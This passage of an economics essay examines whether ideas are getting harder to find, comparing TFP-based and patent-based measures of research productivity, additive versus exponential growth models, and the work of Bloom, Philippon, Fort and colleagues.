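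A comment in the published code gives the reasons. Deaths from cancer had risen between 1975 and the early 1990s, perhaps because fewer people were dying of other causes first, while much of the improvement in heart disease came from fewer people getting it. Guzey and colleagues suspect the authors picked the combination that gave tidy results. Each choice is defensible, but the two results measure different achievements, so converting years into percentages would not make them comparable.

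Measuring ideas by crop yields raises a related problem. Weeds and pests evolve resistance to the chemicals farmers use, so yields would fall if research stopped. A new herbicide that only replaces one that no longer works adds nothing to yields, so it counts as no idea in either unit. If a growing share of agricultural research goes into holding yields steady, as Guzey and colleagues think plausible, measured research productivity will fall even though researchers solve as many problems as before.

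### The wheat example and the authors' reply

Guzey and colleagues use a hypothetical history of wheat yields to show how the choice of unit can determine whether ideas appear to be getting harder to find. In 1970, an acre yields 100 bushels, and the yield is growing by 3 percent a year. The growth rate falls a little every year, reaching 2 percent in 2010. The number of researchers stays constant.

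In the proportional unit, research productivity has fallen by 33 percent, because the same researchers now produce 2 percent growth instead of 3. In the level unit, it has risen by 80 percent, because the yearly gain has gone from 3 bushels to 5.4. Guzey and colleagues suggest that an idea might add a fixed number of bushels, however high the yield already is, because higher yields could attract more pests, which would limit the gain from a new technique.

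The arithmetic is correct, and the invented example has a β of about 0.4, which is within the disputed range. Actual wheat is outside that range. Bloom and colleagues estimated its β at 3.7 or 6.8, depending on which research they counted, because yields grew by only about 0.9 percent a year while research effort rose. The example shows that the choice of unit can matter for a crop, but both units lead to the same conclusion for actual wheat.

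Bloom and his co-authors replied in September 2021, in a note that Guzey and colleagues printed with their essay. They said they had focused on exponential growth because ideas have no natural unit and because such growth has raised living standards in countries like the United States for more than a century. They argued that sustaining it now takes more and more research effort. Anyone who disputes this for chips, they wrote, would have to believe that as many researchers of constant quality worked on Moore's law in 1975 as in 2005. They added that linear growth in some fields strengthens their case, because if research effort has to grow exponentially just to keep output rising linearly, exponential growth must be harder still.

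This last argument also holds in the level unit. When output rises by the same amount each year and research effort keeps growing, each researcher produces a smaller gain than before in both absolute and percentage terms. The linear growth that Guzey and colleagues found in crops and TFP therefore makes the conclusion less dependent on the unit. Under steady growth, the units disagree only if output grows faster than research effort. Among the case studies, that happened only with chips, where both sides agree that growth was exponential.

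The two sides are mostly answering different questions. Bloom and colleagues asked whether a constant number of researchers can sustain constant exponential growth. Guzey and colleagues accept that the answer depends only on the growth rate and the number of researchers, not on the form of an idea. They doubt some of the data, but they call it "unequivocal" that doubling chip density takes more researchers than it used to, if one accepts the estimates of research effort. On this question, Bloom and colleagues have the stronger argument.

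Guzey and colleagues asked whether researchers are finding fewer ideas, in something like the everyday sense of the word. Answering that would require studying how ideas work in each field, for example by finding out what individual advances in chip design or cancer treatment contributed. Bloom and colleagues did not attempt this. Yet in an article for *MIT Sloan Management Review*, they told business readers that "unique, original, and untapped ideas are getting more expensive to find", without explaining how they defined an idea. The criticism of that sentence is fair. Guzey and colleagues do not claim to know the answer either, and say that good enough measures of innovation don't yet exist.

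The paper's reputation has added to the confusion. In *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, Clancy notes that the paper was ostensibly a test of a prediction from growth models, but is better known for showing how much more research each improvement now takes. For a single technology, that second finding doesn't depend on a theory of ideas. If a firm's goal is to double the density of its chips, it can use the 18-fold figure to estimate how much more research that now takes.

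In his comment for Equitable Growth, Brad DeLong came close to asking whether a doubling is the right goal. He agreed that progress was getting harder in what he called the "level-log specification", which relates the number of researchers to the logarithm of productivity, but he doubted that this should be the benchmark. A test of models like Romer's has to use this specification, but readers who aren't interested in testing those models need another reason to use it.

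DeLong also wrote that innovations naturally have less effect on human "utility" now that people are so much richer, and asked why that should surprise anyone. Economists often assume that well-being rises with the logarithm of income, so that an extra $1,000 a year means about ten times as much to someone who earns $10,000 as to someone who earns $100,000. If so, equal percentage gains add equal amounts to well-being, and the proportional unit measures ideas by how much they benefit people.

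There is good reason to measure ideas in percentages, but doing so changes what the decline means. For the American economy, the 41-fold fall in research productivity is the product of a 14-fold fall in the absolute amount each researcher adds to total factor productivity (TFP) and a threefold rise in TFP. Only the 14-fold fall reflects research getting harder. The remaining factor of three arises because the same absolute gain is a smaller percentage of a higher TFP.

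## Total factor productivity as the measure of idea output

Economists do not observe total factor productivity (TFP) directly. They calculate it as a residual, usually by assuming that an economy's output, Y, depends on its capital, K, and its labour, L, in the following way:

Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α)

Here A is TFP and α is capital's share of national income (not the tail exponent of the search models). Anyone with figures for output, capital, labour and α can solve for A. In growth rates, the equation becomes

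(growth of A) = (growth of Y) − α · (growth of K) − (1 − α) · (growth of L)

If output grows by 3 percent, capital by 4 percent and hours worked by 1 percent, and α is 0.3, TFP grows by 1.1 percent.

To treat that 1.1 percent as the year's output of ideas, an economist must assume that only ideas raise TFP and that a steady flow of ideas makes TFP grow by a steady percentage rather than a steady amount.

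### What moves TFP besides ideas

Every error or omission on the right-hand side of the growth equation ends up in A. Raising α from 0.3 to 0.4 in the example lowers TFP growth by more than a quarter, to 0.8 percent. Erdil and colleagues explain that economists usually set labour's weight equal to wages' share of national income and assume that the two weights add up to one. This biases TFP if wage data miss some forms of pay, if land or natural resources matter, or if firms have substantial market power.

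TFP estimates also differ in how they treat schooling, and *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2022) compares American series to show the effect. With labour measured as hours worked, adjusted for workers' education, TFP rose each year by an average of 0.021 of its 1947 level. Adding the effect of education back into TFP raises the figure to 0.028. Nearly a quarter of the larger figure therefore reflects better-educated workers. The smaller figure is the better measure of ideas because it leaves out gains from longer education, which are not new ideas.

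Output can also rise because an economy makes better use of the people and techniques it already has. Philippon cites work by Chang-Tai Hsieh and colleagues, who attribute 20 to 40 percent of the growth in American labour productivity over about sixty years to a better allocation of talent, as women and black men entered occupations that had been largely closed to them. Some models therefore split TFP into a stock of ideas and a misallocation term. If TFP grows by 1.5 percent a year and better allocation accounts for 0.5 percentage points of that, the stock of ideas grows by only 1 percent, and the estimated returns to research, r, fall by a third.

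Guzey and colleagues make the more basic objection that TFP does not measure technology. American TFP fell by about 2 percent between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose 38-fold, crop yields rose 16 percent and life expectancy rose by 2.6 years. If TFP measured technology, American technology would have regressed in those years. Those were years of economic crisis, but they find longer stagnation elsewhere. TFP was lower in Italy in 2019 than in 1970, although real income per person had doubled, and lower in Britain in 2019 than in 2003.

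Firms in Italy and Britain could use most of the same inventions as firms in the United States, so something other than the supply of ideas must explain much of the difference in TFP. This is a good reason not to treat TFP from one decade or one country as a record of innovation. The objection is weaker for a comparison across eight decades in the United States, because recessions largely average out over that period. The main risk to such a comparison is a measurement error that grows over time.

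Free digital services could cause such an error, because people value them far above what they pay. Guzey and colleagues ask readers with a $200,000 salary whether they would rather give up the internet or half their pay. If everyone would give up half their pay, the internet would have at least doubled the value of a given income in about thirty years. An exact doubling would add 2.3 percentage points a year to growth.

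Adding this missed growth to measured TFP growth of about 1 percent in 2000–2014 gives 3.3 percent, nearly twice the rate of the 1930s. But research effort had risen 23-fold, so research productivity in the proportional unit would still have fallen about 13-fold, compared with the 41-fold fall that Bloom and colleagues reported. The calculation does not adjust for benefits that the statistics missed in the 1930s.

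### A straight line or an exponential curve

It is harder to test whether a steady flow of ideas produces steady percentage growth, because nobody has an independent count of ideas. Researchers can at least check whether TFP has grown at a steady percentage rate. Philippon argued that it has not, and that TFP instead grows by roughly constant amounts, which he calls additive growth.

His main data, compiled by Antonin Bergeaud, Gilbert Cette and Rémy Lecat, cover 23 countries from 1890 to 2019. He first fitted a straight line and an exponential curve to American TFP for 1947–1983 and extended both to 2019. The line and the curve fitted the first period about equally well, but after 1983 TFP stayed near the line and fell well below the curve.

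By his estimate, American TFP rises each year by 0.0245 of its 1947 level. That is growth of 2.45 percent in 1947, half that rate about 40 years later, when TFP has doubled, and about 1 percent after 60 years. On this account, American productivity growth has slowed because TFP rises by the same amount each year from a growing base. Output per hour still curves upward, because higher TFP makes it worthwhile to install more capital. With α at 0.3, a doubling of TFP eventually raises output per hour about 2.7-fold.

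Philippon then simulated a forecaster who re-estimates the trend every year and predicts TFP ten years ahead. For the United States since 1890, the typical error was 8.6 percent of average TFP with the additive model, which projects growth by a constant amount each year, and 10.7 percent with the exponential model, which projects growth by a constant percentage. For forecasts twenty years ahead, the errors were 14.5 and 20.9 percent. The additive model was more accurate in all 23 countries, and the exponential model's ten-year errors were 30 to 60 percent larger on average.

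Exponential growth could look linear if it happened to slow by chance. In a revised version of the paper, Philippon (2023) simulated 5,000 histories of 73 years in which growth was exponential, with the same average rate and volatility as in the postwar United States. In the actual data, the additive model's error at ten years was about 1.5 percentage points smaller than the exponential model's. The gap was at least that large in only about 2 percent of the simulated histories, and in about 4 percent of those where growth happened to slow.

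These simulations are strong evidence against a constant growth rate but weaker evidence for a straight line, because the additive forecasts would also do well if the growth rate had drifted down along some other path. In units of American TFP in 1947, the average yearly increment fell from 0.037 before 1991 to 0.016 afterwards in the euro area, and from 0.029 to 0.012 in Japan, so TFP in these economies did not follow a single straight line. The additive model overshot there too, but it did better because the exponential model overshot by more. In the United States, by contrast, the increment rose from 0.023 to 0.027.

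Whether American TFP grows linearly also depends on whether it includes the effect of education. Philippon found no trend in the yearly increment from 1947 to 2019 when he left that effect in. When he removed it, the fitted increment shrank by about two fifths over the period, although the data are too noisy to rule out a constant increment. The evidence for constant increments is therefore weaker for the series that better isolates ideas.

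Even the additive model needs occasional breaks, where the yearly increment changes. Philippon found one in the United States around 1933, when the yearly increment in TFP rose from 0.017 to 0.057 of the 1890 level. He linked it to the large-scale use of electric power and the internal combustion engine. For earlier centuries, he used British income per person as a stand-in for TFP, which required assumptions about hours and capital that he called heroic. He found breaks between 1650 and 1700 and again around 1830.

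The new increment was 0.35 percent of the current level of TFP at the first of these breaks, 0.82 percent at the second and 3.3 percent in the 1930s. Over the centuries, increments therefore grew faster than TFP. Philippon proposed a mixed model in which the increment stays constant within an era, but each year there is a chance of perhaps 0.5 to 1 percent that a new era begins, with an increment proportional to TFP at the time. The period that Bloom and colleagues studied, from the 1930s to 2014, falls almost entirely within one such era.

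### The Bayesian comparison

Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) compared the two models more formally in *Is Growth Additive?*. The first author is Callum Jones of the Federal Reserve Board, not the growth theorist Charles Jones. They used American data for 1890–2022, excluding 1942–1946, and let the trend in each model drift from year to year.

The comparison uses the probabilities that each model would have assigned, in every year, to different levels of TFP ten years later. Each model's score for a year depends on how much probability it gave to the level that actually occurred. The difference between the two models' running total scores measures the evidence for one model over the other.

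The comparison starts with 90 percent of the weight on the exponential model. It counts only a quarter of the difference between the models' total scores, because a few unusual years can swing those totals. A three-point lead therefore multiplies the odds by about two instead of the usual 20. Even so, the weight on the additive model rose from about 10 percent before the 1970s to nearly 100 percent, and it has stayed there except for a dip in the 2000s.

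The evidence came late because growth before the First World War was too slow to distinguish the additive model from the exponential one, and the jump in the 1930s also made them hard to tell apart. Jones and colleagues found that the data in Robert Solow's 1957 study, which ended in 1949, barely favour either model. Their result for the full period held under several changes in method, including one that allowed the exponential model two breaks in its trend and the additive model only one.

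A weight near 100 percent means the additive model is far better than this particular rival. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they could not reject models in which TFP curves upward more gently than an exponential. Semi-endogenous models can produce such paths, because they predict a constant growth rate only when research effort grows at a constant rate.

They also compared the models with forecasts by professional economists and the White House's Council of Economic Advisers, after converting predictions of output per hour into predictions of TFP. The additive model matched the professional forecasts much better, and it also matched the Council's forecasts, except for optimistic ones from 2017–2021. They took this as a sign that people with a reason to be accurate do not expect much upward curvature.

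That inference is doubtful because each professional forecast is a single average growth rate for the next ten years, which does not show the path within the decade. Growth of 1.2 percent a year raises TFP by 12.7 percent in ten years if it compounds and by 12 percent if it does not. Forecasters who believe in exponential growth but lower their estimate of the rate after several poor years would produce much the same numbers. The additive model predicted actual TFP better than the professionals did, especially between 2010 and 2020, which is stronger evidence.

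The international evidence also mostly favours the additive model, which has had smaller forecast errors since 1950 in 22 of the 23 countries. Jones and colleagues name Ireland as the exception, but their table of errors shows that it is Greece. The data for Korea and Taiwan favour the additive model even during their years of "miracle growth". The evidence for China is ambiguous, because its TFP rose sharply after about 1980 and accelerated again between 2000 and 2010.

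The February 2026 draft claimed strong evidence of additive growth "across countries and time periods". In the abstract of a later version, Jones and colleagues claim strong evidence only for the United States and call the international series "consistent with" the additive model. They also describe American growth as "conditionally additive". The narrower claim better fits the euro area and Japanese results.

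### What steady increments do to research productivity

Suppose that TFP does grow by a constant amount, b, each year. Research productivity in the two units is then

proportional unit: b / (A · S)

level unit: b / S

If a constant research effort, S, adds the same amount to TFP, A, each year, research productivity is constant in the level unit but falls as 1/A in the proportional unit. With Philippon's constant annual increment, American TFP rose about 2.8-fold between 1947 and 2019. Measured in the proportional unit, ideas would have appeared to become about 2.8 times harder to find over that period, even if the number of researchers had not changed.

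Research effort, however, rose 23-fold. The table compares Bloom and colleagues' figures with what steady increments would imply, both under constant effort and with that rise.

| Case, with TFP tripling | Change in the yearly increment | Fall in research productivity, level unit | Fall, proportional unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant effort, steady increments | none | none | 3-fold |
| Effort up 23-fold, steady increments | none | 23-fold | 69-fold |
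| Effort up 23-fold, growth rates used by Bloom and colleagues | up about 1.7-fold | 14-fold | 41-fold |

If TFP had grown by strictly equal increments, the measured decline in research productivity would have been larger than Bloom and colleagues reported. In their data, TFP growth slowed slightly less than it would have along a straight line, so the increments rose somewhat.

The same arithmetic limits what we can learn from the path of TFP about the idea production function. When the left side of that function is the absolute change in A, φ measures how past discoveries affect new ones. Philippon wrote in the 2023 revision that his results suggest φ is zero, and the 2026 paper puts it close to zero for the economy as a whole.

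That conclusion holds only if research effort is constant or has little effect on growth. With φ at zero and λ at one, a 23-fold rise in effort should have made the yearly increment 23 times larger. The increment rose only 1.7-fold while TFP tripled, so with λ still at one, φ must be about −2.4. This means a β of 3.4, the value in the 2017 working paper by Bloom and colleagues. Their 2020 journal version gives 3.1.

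Philippon wrote in the 2022 paper that additive growth "does not necessarily solve the research productivity puzzle", because the puzzle concerns how research produces ideas rather than the path of TFP. The 2026 paper omits the word "necessarily". Models in which everyone can use the same idea usually predict that more researchers will speed up growth, whether growth is additive or exponential.

His theoretical argument for additive growth is mainly against models where β is zero, such as Romer's. In Romer's model the flow of new ideas is proportional to past discoveries, and he saw no reason why it should be.

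He also imagined that the productivity jump of the 1930s had come twenty years earlier. He calculated that output today would be about twice as high if growth were exponential, but only about 15 percent higher if it were additive, and he found the doubling wildly implausible. This is a fair objection to Romer's model, but not to semi-endogenous models, in which β is above zero. In those models an early lead shrinks in percentage terms as TFP rises, because later improvements become harder to find.

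Official figures may exaggerate the growth of research, since formal spending on research and development covers only part of innovation and data from before the Second World War are scarce. This is one of several possible explanations for why increments have stayed steady while the number of researchers has grown. But for research productivity to have stayed constant even in the level unit, true effort could have risen only about 1.7-fold since the 1930s.

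Another possibility, which Philippon took from Alwyn Young, is that the number of products grows with the number of researchers, but the case studies by Bloom and colleagues are evidence against this.

Finally, Philippon suggests that returns to research diminish steeply. If knowledge grows exponentially along with the number of researchers, but TFP follows only the logarithm of knowledge, TFP rises by a constant amount each year, as it would if researchers were searching an exponential tail. This fits both the linear growth of TFP and the growth in research effort, but it assumes that each researcher adds less and less to TFP.

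## Patent counts as the measure of idea output

A patent gives its owner the exclusive right to an invention for a limited time. Patent offices date and publish every grant, so patent counts provide a tally of inventions that, unlike TFP, doesn't depend on how fast the economy grows. Dividing the tally by research effort gives a second measure of research productivity.

Measuring idea output by patent counts means assuming that each patent is one idea and that the average patent is as big an idea in one decade as in the next. Whether the average patent stays the same size depends on the unit used to measure it. Counting patents is equivalent to using the proportional unit if the average patent always raises productivity by the same percentage, and to using the level unit if it always raises productivity by the same absolute amount.

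### Flat patenting as support for proportional ideas

For much of the twentieth century, American data fitted the assumption that each patent raises productivity by a constant percentage. The yearly number of patents stayed roughly flat while productivity grew at a fairly steady percentage rate, so percentage growth per patent stayed about the same. If each patent had added a constant amount instead, productivity would have grown linearly and its percentage growth rate would have fallen. Research effort kept rising, so both patents and percentage growth per researcher fell. Kortum's search model fits this pattern because improvements on the best known technique become ever rarer but stay the same percentage size.

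The economist Zvi Griliches doubted that falling patents per research dollar meant that ideas were running out. In *Patents* (1989), he blamed the drop in patenting in the 1970s on a cycle of tight budgets and inefficiency at the Patent Office. That did not explain why patents, especially those of American residents, had grown more slowly than research spending over a longer period. In a survey, *Patent Statistics as Economic Indicators* (1990), he attributed this long decline to a change in what patents mean, not to diminishing returns.

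Griliches conjectured that a patent in the 1980s represented more invention than one in the 1950s. If he was right, the output of ideas rose while the patent count stayed flat. But percentage growth per patent had not risen, so a given amount of invention must then have contributed less to growth. The conjecture therefore places the difficulty after research instead of in research itself.

American firms obtained about four times as many patents a year in 2012–2016 as in 1977–1981, a ratio calculated from the firm counts and averages in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026). Productivity growth did not rise with patenting, so percentage growth per patent fell to roughly a quarter of its earlier level. The decline is only a little smaller with the level unit, which measures absolute gains. If output per worker grew by 1.5 percent a year over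 those 35 years, its yearly absolute gain rose about 1.7-fold, so the gain per patent fell to about 40 percent of its earlier level.

The flat count is therefore no longer evidence that ideas are proportional improvements. Either the average patent now raises productivity by a smaller proportion, or something other than ideas has held growth back. Jones's combinatorial model could accommodate smaller improvements per patent. With a normal tail, productivity in that model grows half as fast as the number of records, so patenting that rises by 4 percent a year, as it did here, would go with productivity growth of 2 percent. The match is suggestive at best, because it assumes that every patent is a record and that patenting habits have not changed.

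### From research to patents

Fort and colleagues linked American patents to Census Bureau records of private non-farm employers from 1977 to 2021. They dated each patent by its application, which is closer to the time of the research, and stopped counting at 2016 because applications take 2.6 years on average to be granted. Their links cover 89 percent of domestic patents at the start and 85 percent at the end, so the linked counts slightly understate any rise in patenting.

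Real research spending in these data rose 2.9-fold, and patents per research dollar rose to about 1.5 times their initial level. Fort and colleagues adjusted spending for consumer prices, whereas Bloom and colleagues divided it by skilled wages. Because skilled wages have risen faster than consumer prices, dividing by wages would give a smaller rise in research effort and a larger rise in patents per unit of effort.

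Among companies listed on the stock market, however, patents per research dollar fell overall. Many earlier studies used only these companies, whose share of domestic U.S. patents fell from 63 to 55 percent. Manufacturers' share fell further, from 78 percent in the 1970s to 30 percent in the 2010s. Part of the 1.5-fold rise in the wider sample may come from a change in who answered the government's research surveys, which until 1992 went only to manufacturers already known to do research.

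A second measure avoids some of this by comparing each firm with itself over time. Fort and colleagues estimated the elasticity of patents to R&D, meaning the percentage by which a firm's yearly patents rise when its accumulated research spending rises by 1 percent. The elasticity rose from about 0.26 in 1977–1981 to about 0.5 in 2012–2016 (0.48 in their text, 0.506 in their full table of estimates). A firm that doubled its accumulated research spending would have gained about 20 percent more patents in the first period and about 42 percent more in the last. The elasticity also rose when they replaced research spending with payroll in laboratories, in professional and management offices or in the whole firm.

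These estimates are not causal, because a firm with good prospects may increase both research and patenting. Fort and colleagues reply that shocks to firms' prospects would have to grow over time to produce a rising elasticity, and that such growth would be odd if ideas were getting harder to find.

The third measure is the average number of patents per firm in each five-year period after controlling for research. It declined significantly in only two of 18 versions of the calculation. But one of those two is the most conventional version, which uses patent grants as output and research spending as input.

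The second and third measures have to be interpreted together, because the period average in this equation is the predicted count for a firm with one unit of research stock. If the elasticity rises, that prediction can fall even when a typical firm patents as much as before. Taken at face value, the estimates imply that only firms with large enough research stocks got more patents from a given stock in the 2010s than in the 1970s.

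All three measures count patents per year, which corresponds to the absolute change in A, so they track research productivity in the level unit. With λ at one, this productivity rises with A whenever β is below one. A 1.5-fold rise in patents per dollar is therefore evidence against a β above one for patents, but it is compatible with a β of one half, which is enough for semi-endogenous models because they require only a β above zero. Percentage growth of the patent stock (the running total of patents) per research dollar may still have fallen. It fell if the stock grew by more than about 1.2 percent a year, because the stock then rose by more than patents per dollar did.

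### From patents to growth

Fort and colleagues next related each firm's five-year growth in sales per worker to the growth of its patent stock. In 1977–1982, 10 percentage points more patent growth went with 1.2 points more growth in sales per worker. By 2012–2017 the figure was 3.7 points. But it had already reached 4.7 in 1982–1987 and ranged from 2.3 to 4.4 after that, so the link is better described as steady than as strengthening.

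The growth that patents, firm size and firm age leave unexplained declined after a peak in 1987–1992, but only to near its 1977–1982 level by 2012–2017. The peak is partly an artefact, because the sales data first covered finance, insurance and real estate in 1992. In the abstract of the 2025 version, Fort and colleagues had reported "strong evidence" of decreases in output unrelated to patenting. That claim is too strong, given that unexplained growth ended near its starting level.

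They also split the total sales growth of patenting firms into the parts associated with patents, with employment and with everything else. The table gives percentages over five years, and some rows are off by one point because of rounding.

| Period | Sales growth | Part that goes with patents | Part that goes with employment | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977–1982 | −5 | 1 | 9 | −15 |
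| 1982–1987 | 12 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| 1987–1992 | 27 | 2 | 6 | 19 |
| 1992–1997 | 11 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 1997–2002 | 15 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| 2002–2007 | 10 | 3 | −1 | 8 |
| 2007–2012 | −6 | 2 | −5 | −3 |
| 2012–2017 | 6 | 2 | 5 | −1 |

Patents are associated with about a quarter of total growth over the four decades. That part never turns negative, but it doesn't rise either, even though research spending nearly tripled and firms turned it into patents at least as well as before. Fort and colleagues explain that more research raises the number of patents per year, while sales growth in their equation depends on the percentage growth of the patent stock. In the terms used here, they count ideas in the level unit to measure how well research produces them and in the proportional unit to measure what ideas do for growth.

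With the switch to percentage growth in patents, the link to sales growth can stay steady while an extra patent matters less and less to firms that already have many. A firm with 100 patents needs one more to increase its stock by 1 percent, and a firm with 400 needs four. If a 1 percent increase goes with the same sales growth at both firms, each extra patent contributes a quarter as much at the larger one. Fort and colleagues argue that worsening patents would have weakened the link. That would be true if new patents were worse than the ones a firm already held, but not if each extra patent mattered less because the firm had more of them.

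### Why patents and TFP give opposite verdicts

The two measures of research productivity are related by an identity:

growth / research effort = (patents / research effort) × (growth / patents)

Since the late 1970s, growth has been roughly steady while research effort has risen 2.9-fold, so growth per unit of effort has fallen 2.9-fold. Patents per unit of effort have risen 1.5-fold, so growth per patent must have fallen more than fourfold. Economists who measure ideas by productivity growth treat the 2.9-fold fall as a decline in research productivity, while those who measure ideas by patents conclude that research has become more productive and that the larger decline is in the growth that follows from each patent.

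Fort and colleagues object that Bloom and colleagues attribute any fall in growth per researcher to β, the effect of a growing stock of ideas, and can fit every industry and period by choosing a new β for each. This criticism of the explanation is fair, because a change in regulation or competition that lowered θ would produce the same data. But the finding that steady exponential growth takes more researchers than it used to holds under either explanation.

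### Whether patents have become smaller

Changes in patent law can alter the count without any change in invention. In 1982, Congress moved patent appeals to a single specialist court, which many lawyers considered friendlier to patent owners. If patents become easier to obtain or more useful in court, firms will file for smaller inventions or split one invention among several patents. Fort and colleagues' period averages absorb any such change that affects all firms alike. This protects their elasticities, but a flat average could then result from looser rules offsetting a decline in ideas.

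Economists try to correct for size by giving more weight to better patents. Fort and colleagues counted the citations each patent received from other firms' patents within five years of its grant. They left out firms' citations to their own patents, which may reflect a thicket of patents meant to keep competitors away. Citations per research dollar rose steadily and then levelled off in the last decade, and they rose for listed companies too. Part of the rise may be inflation, because if four times as many patents each cite as many predecessors as before, total citations quadruple even if no patent is better.

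A second method scores patents by their text. Bryan Kelly and colleagues give a patent a high score if its wording differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Fort and colleagues call the top 5 percent of all patents since 1836 by this score breakthroughs. Breakthroughs per research dollar surged with personal computers and the internet, then fell steeply, but ended above their starting level. Breakthroughs also moved to different industries, and manufacturers' share of breakthroughs dropped from 73 to 12 percent.

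The measure removes differences between years from the scores before ranking the patents. A decline shared by all of a year's patents would therefore not reduce the number of breakthroughs, so the measure is better at finding bursts of novelty in particular fields than at detecting a general decline in what each patent contributes.

Market value shows the opposite trend. Leonid Kogan and colleagues estimate a patent's value from how its owner's share price moves when the patent office grants it. A 2025 essay in the magazine Asterisk reports that, in the earlier version of Fort and colleagues' paper, the average patent's stock-market value had fallen over time. The essay interprets this as firms making better technologies but earning less from them. The average value would also fall if inventions were getting smaller. The measure covers only listed companies, and it reflects the owner's gains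 rather than the economy's.

Patents can also be weighted by renewals, as Griliches, Pakes and Hall (1986) recommended in *The Value of Patents as Indicators of Inventive Activity* when the American data became available. An owner who pays to keep a patent in force shows that it is worth at least the fee to them, so these weights also measure private value.

Citations and text give some reason to think that the average patent has not shrunk enough to explain a fourfold fall in growth per patent. But both measures depend on the number of patents, and the one monetary measure suggests the opposite. Patent counts also omit some ideas. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that firms keep some inventions secret, and that unpatented ideas could matter more for growth than patented ones and be getting harder to find.

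### What could weaken growth after the patent

If patents represent ideas as large as before, something else must have reduced what the economy gains from them. Fort and colleagues suspect that ideas now spread less between firms. Their firm-level link captures what a company gains from its own patents, while any gain from other firms' ideas falls under "everything else", which was negative after 2007. They note that companies with more than 10,000 workers regained their share of breakthroughs around that time, perhaps because they had become better at keeping their ideas from rivals. Their explanation is a conjecture because they did not measure spillovers directly.

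The Asterisk essay describes related work by Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates, who trace most of the decline in American business dynamism to lagging firms no longer catching up with leaders, which they call slower diffusion of knowledge. The essay objects that their model contains only a probability of catching up, which could fall for other reasons, such as regulation or lack of finance.

Growth also depends on whether productive firms win customers from less productive ones. Suppose a firm with a productivity of 150 has 60 percent of a market and a firm with a productivity of 100 has the rest, so average productivity is 130. If the better firm's share drops to 50 percent, the average falls to 125, although neither firm has lost any knowledge. The essay cites Ryan Decker and colleagues, who found in Census data that average productivity growth within firms had held up while less productive firms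 gained market share.

Another possibility is that firms increasingly undo one another's gains. Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, found that the response of American manufacturers' TFP to their own research rose sharply between 1976 and 2018. They concluded that research must also become obsolete faster, and reported sharply rising technological rivalry. Each firm can then earn more from research while the total grows no faster, because part of its gain comes at other firms' expense.

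Some of the missing growth may have occurred abroad. Fort and colleagues count only sales by American establishments, but many of the firms that patent most now design products in the United States and have other companies make them elsewhere.

The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* applies the dispute to AI. A large supply of artificial researchers could make up for a lower yield per researcher if that is the only problem, but if the obstacles come after invention, the extra researchers would produce more patents without a matching rise in growth.

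### Elasticities from patents and from productivity

Estimates of the elasticity of patents to research go back to the 1980s. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) lists American results of 0.12 to 0.3 from Kortum, 0.16 to 0.34 from Bronwyn Hall and colleagues, and 0.56 from Ariel Pakes and Griliches. Fort and colleagues' estimates start within this range and rise to near its top. Jerry Hausman, Hall and Griliches had found the opposite trend among 128 listed firms around 1970, with the elasticity falling from 0.48 to 0.34.

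Many of these figures are close to 0.3, the value of r (the returns to research) that Bloom and colleagues' TFP estimates imply for the American economy. This is a coincidence, because the two sets of estimates measure different things.

| Estimate | What rises | What responds | Typical size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent elasticity | one firm's research | that firm's patents per year | 0.1 to 0.3 in most older studies, about 0.5 recently |
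| Productivity elasticity | the stock of past research | the level of productivity | usually below 0.1 in the studies Kortum cited |
| Returns to research, r | research effort in the whole economy | TFP, in steady growth | about 0.3 |

In a patent equation, the period averages absorb the economy's whole stock of ideas, so the elasticity can't show whether a larger stock makes new ideas harder to find, which is what β measures. The elasticity resembles λ, but only for a single firm. When two firms race for the same patent, extra research by one raises its own count partly at the other's expense, so the total rises by less than the firm's elasticity suggests.

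Substituting a patent elasticity for r would therefore be a mistake, because the elasticity changes the estimate of β but not r. Suppose research effort grows by 4 percent a year and TFP by 1 percent, so that r is 0.25. Then β must be 4 if λ is 1, and 1.2 if λ is 0.3, a value taken from a patent equation.

A productivity elasticity measures the response of output to research, so it includes the step from patents to output. In Fort and colleagues' data, it is approximately the elasticity of patents to research multiplied by the response of sales per worker to patent growth. This gives about 0.03 in the first period (0.26 × 0.12) and 0.18 in the last (0.5 × 0.37). These values are smaller than the patent elasticities because a 1 percent larger patent stock goes with much less than 1 percent more sales per worker.

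Some studies also use patents to estimate the effect of the existing stock of ideas, and these estimates conflict most clearly with those based on TFP. From Michael Porter and Scott Stern's work on international patents, Besiroglu and colleagues report values between 0.02 and 1.19 for φ, the exponent on the stock of ideas. Since φ equals 1 − β, β lies between about −0.2 and 1, compared with the 3.1 that Bloom and colleagues give for American TFP in their journal version. A larger stock of ideas therefore makes each researcher more productive when output is measured by patents, but makes even the next absolute gain harder to achieve when output is measured by TFP.

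## How the output unit enters an estimate of returns to research

In steady growth, we can find the returns to research, r, without knowing λ or β, because r is the ratio of two growth rates:

r = (growth rate of A) / (growth rate of S)

American TFP grew by 1.41 percent a year from 1948 to 2014 and research effort grew by 5.15 percent, so r is about 0.27. For computer chips, the corresponding rates are 35 percent and 6.8 percent, so r is about 5. The calculation uses only the first and last values of each series, which makes it attractive in fields with little data. Erdil and colleagues call it the naive method and recommend it only for rough estimates.

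### When the ratio works

The formula is exact if A and S both grow at constant rates. To see what happens otherwise, multiply both sides of the idea production function by β · A^β. The left side becomes the yearly change in A^β:

(absolute change in A^β) = βθ · S^λ

A^β is therefore its starting value plus everything that research has added since. If effort grows steadily, the added part eventually grows at λ times the growth rate of S. Once research has added enough to make the starting value unimportant, A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of S. Until then, the ratio of A's growth rate to that of S can be far from r.

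In the extreme case, research effort is constant. If λ and β are both one, A then rises by the same amount every year. The ratio is infinite because effort doesn't grow, even though r is 1. The ratio is also too high in a young field where A is still growing faster than it can in the long run, and too low just after a surge in research effort that has yet to raise A.

A useful check on the ratio's accuracy is how often S^λ doubled during the period. For American TFP, with λ at one, it doubled about every 13 years, or five times between 1948 and 2014, so the ratio should be fairly accurate. The ratio is also close to the 0.25 that Erdil and colleagues get from a full statistical fit.

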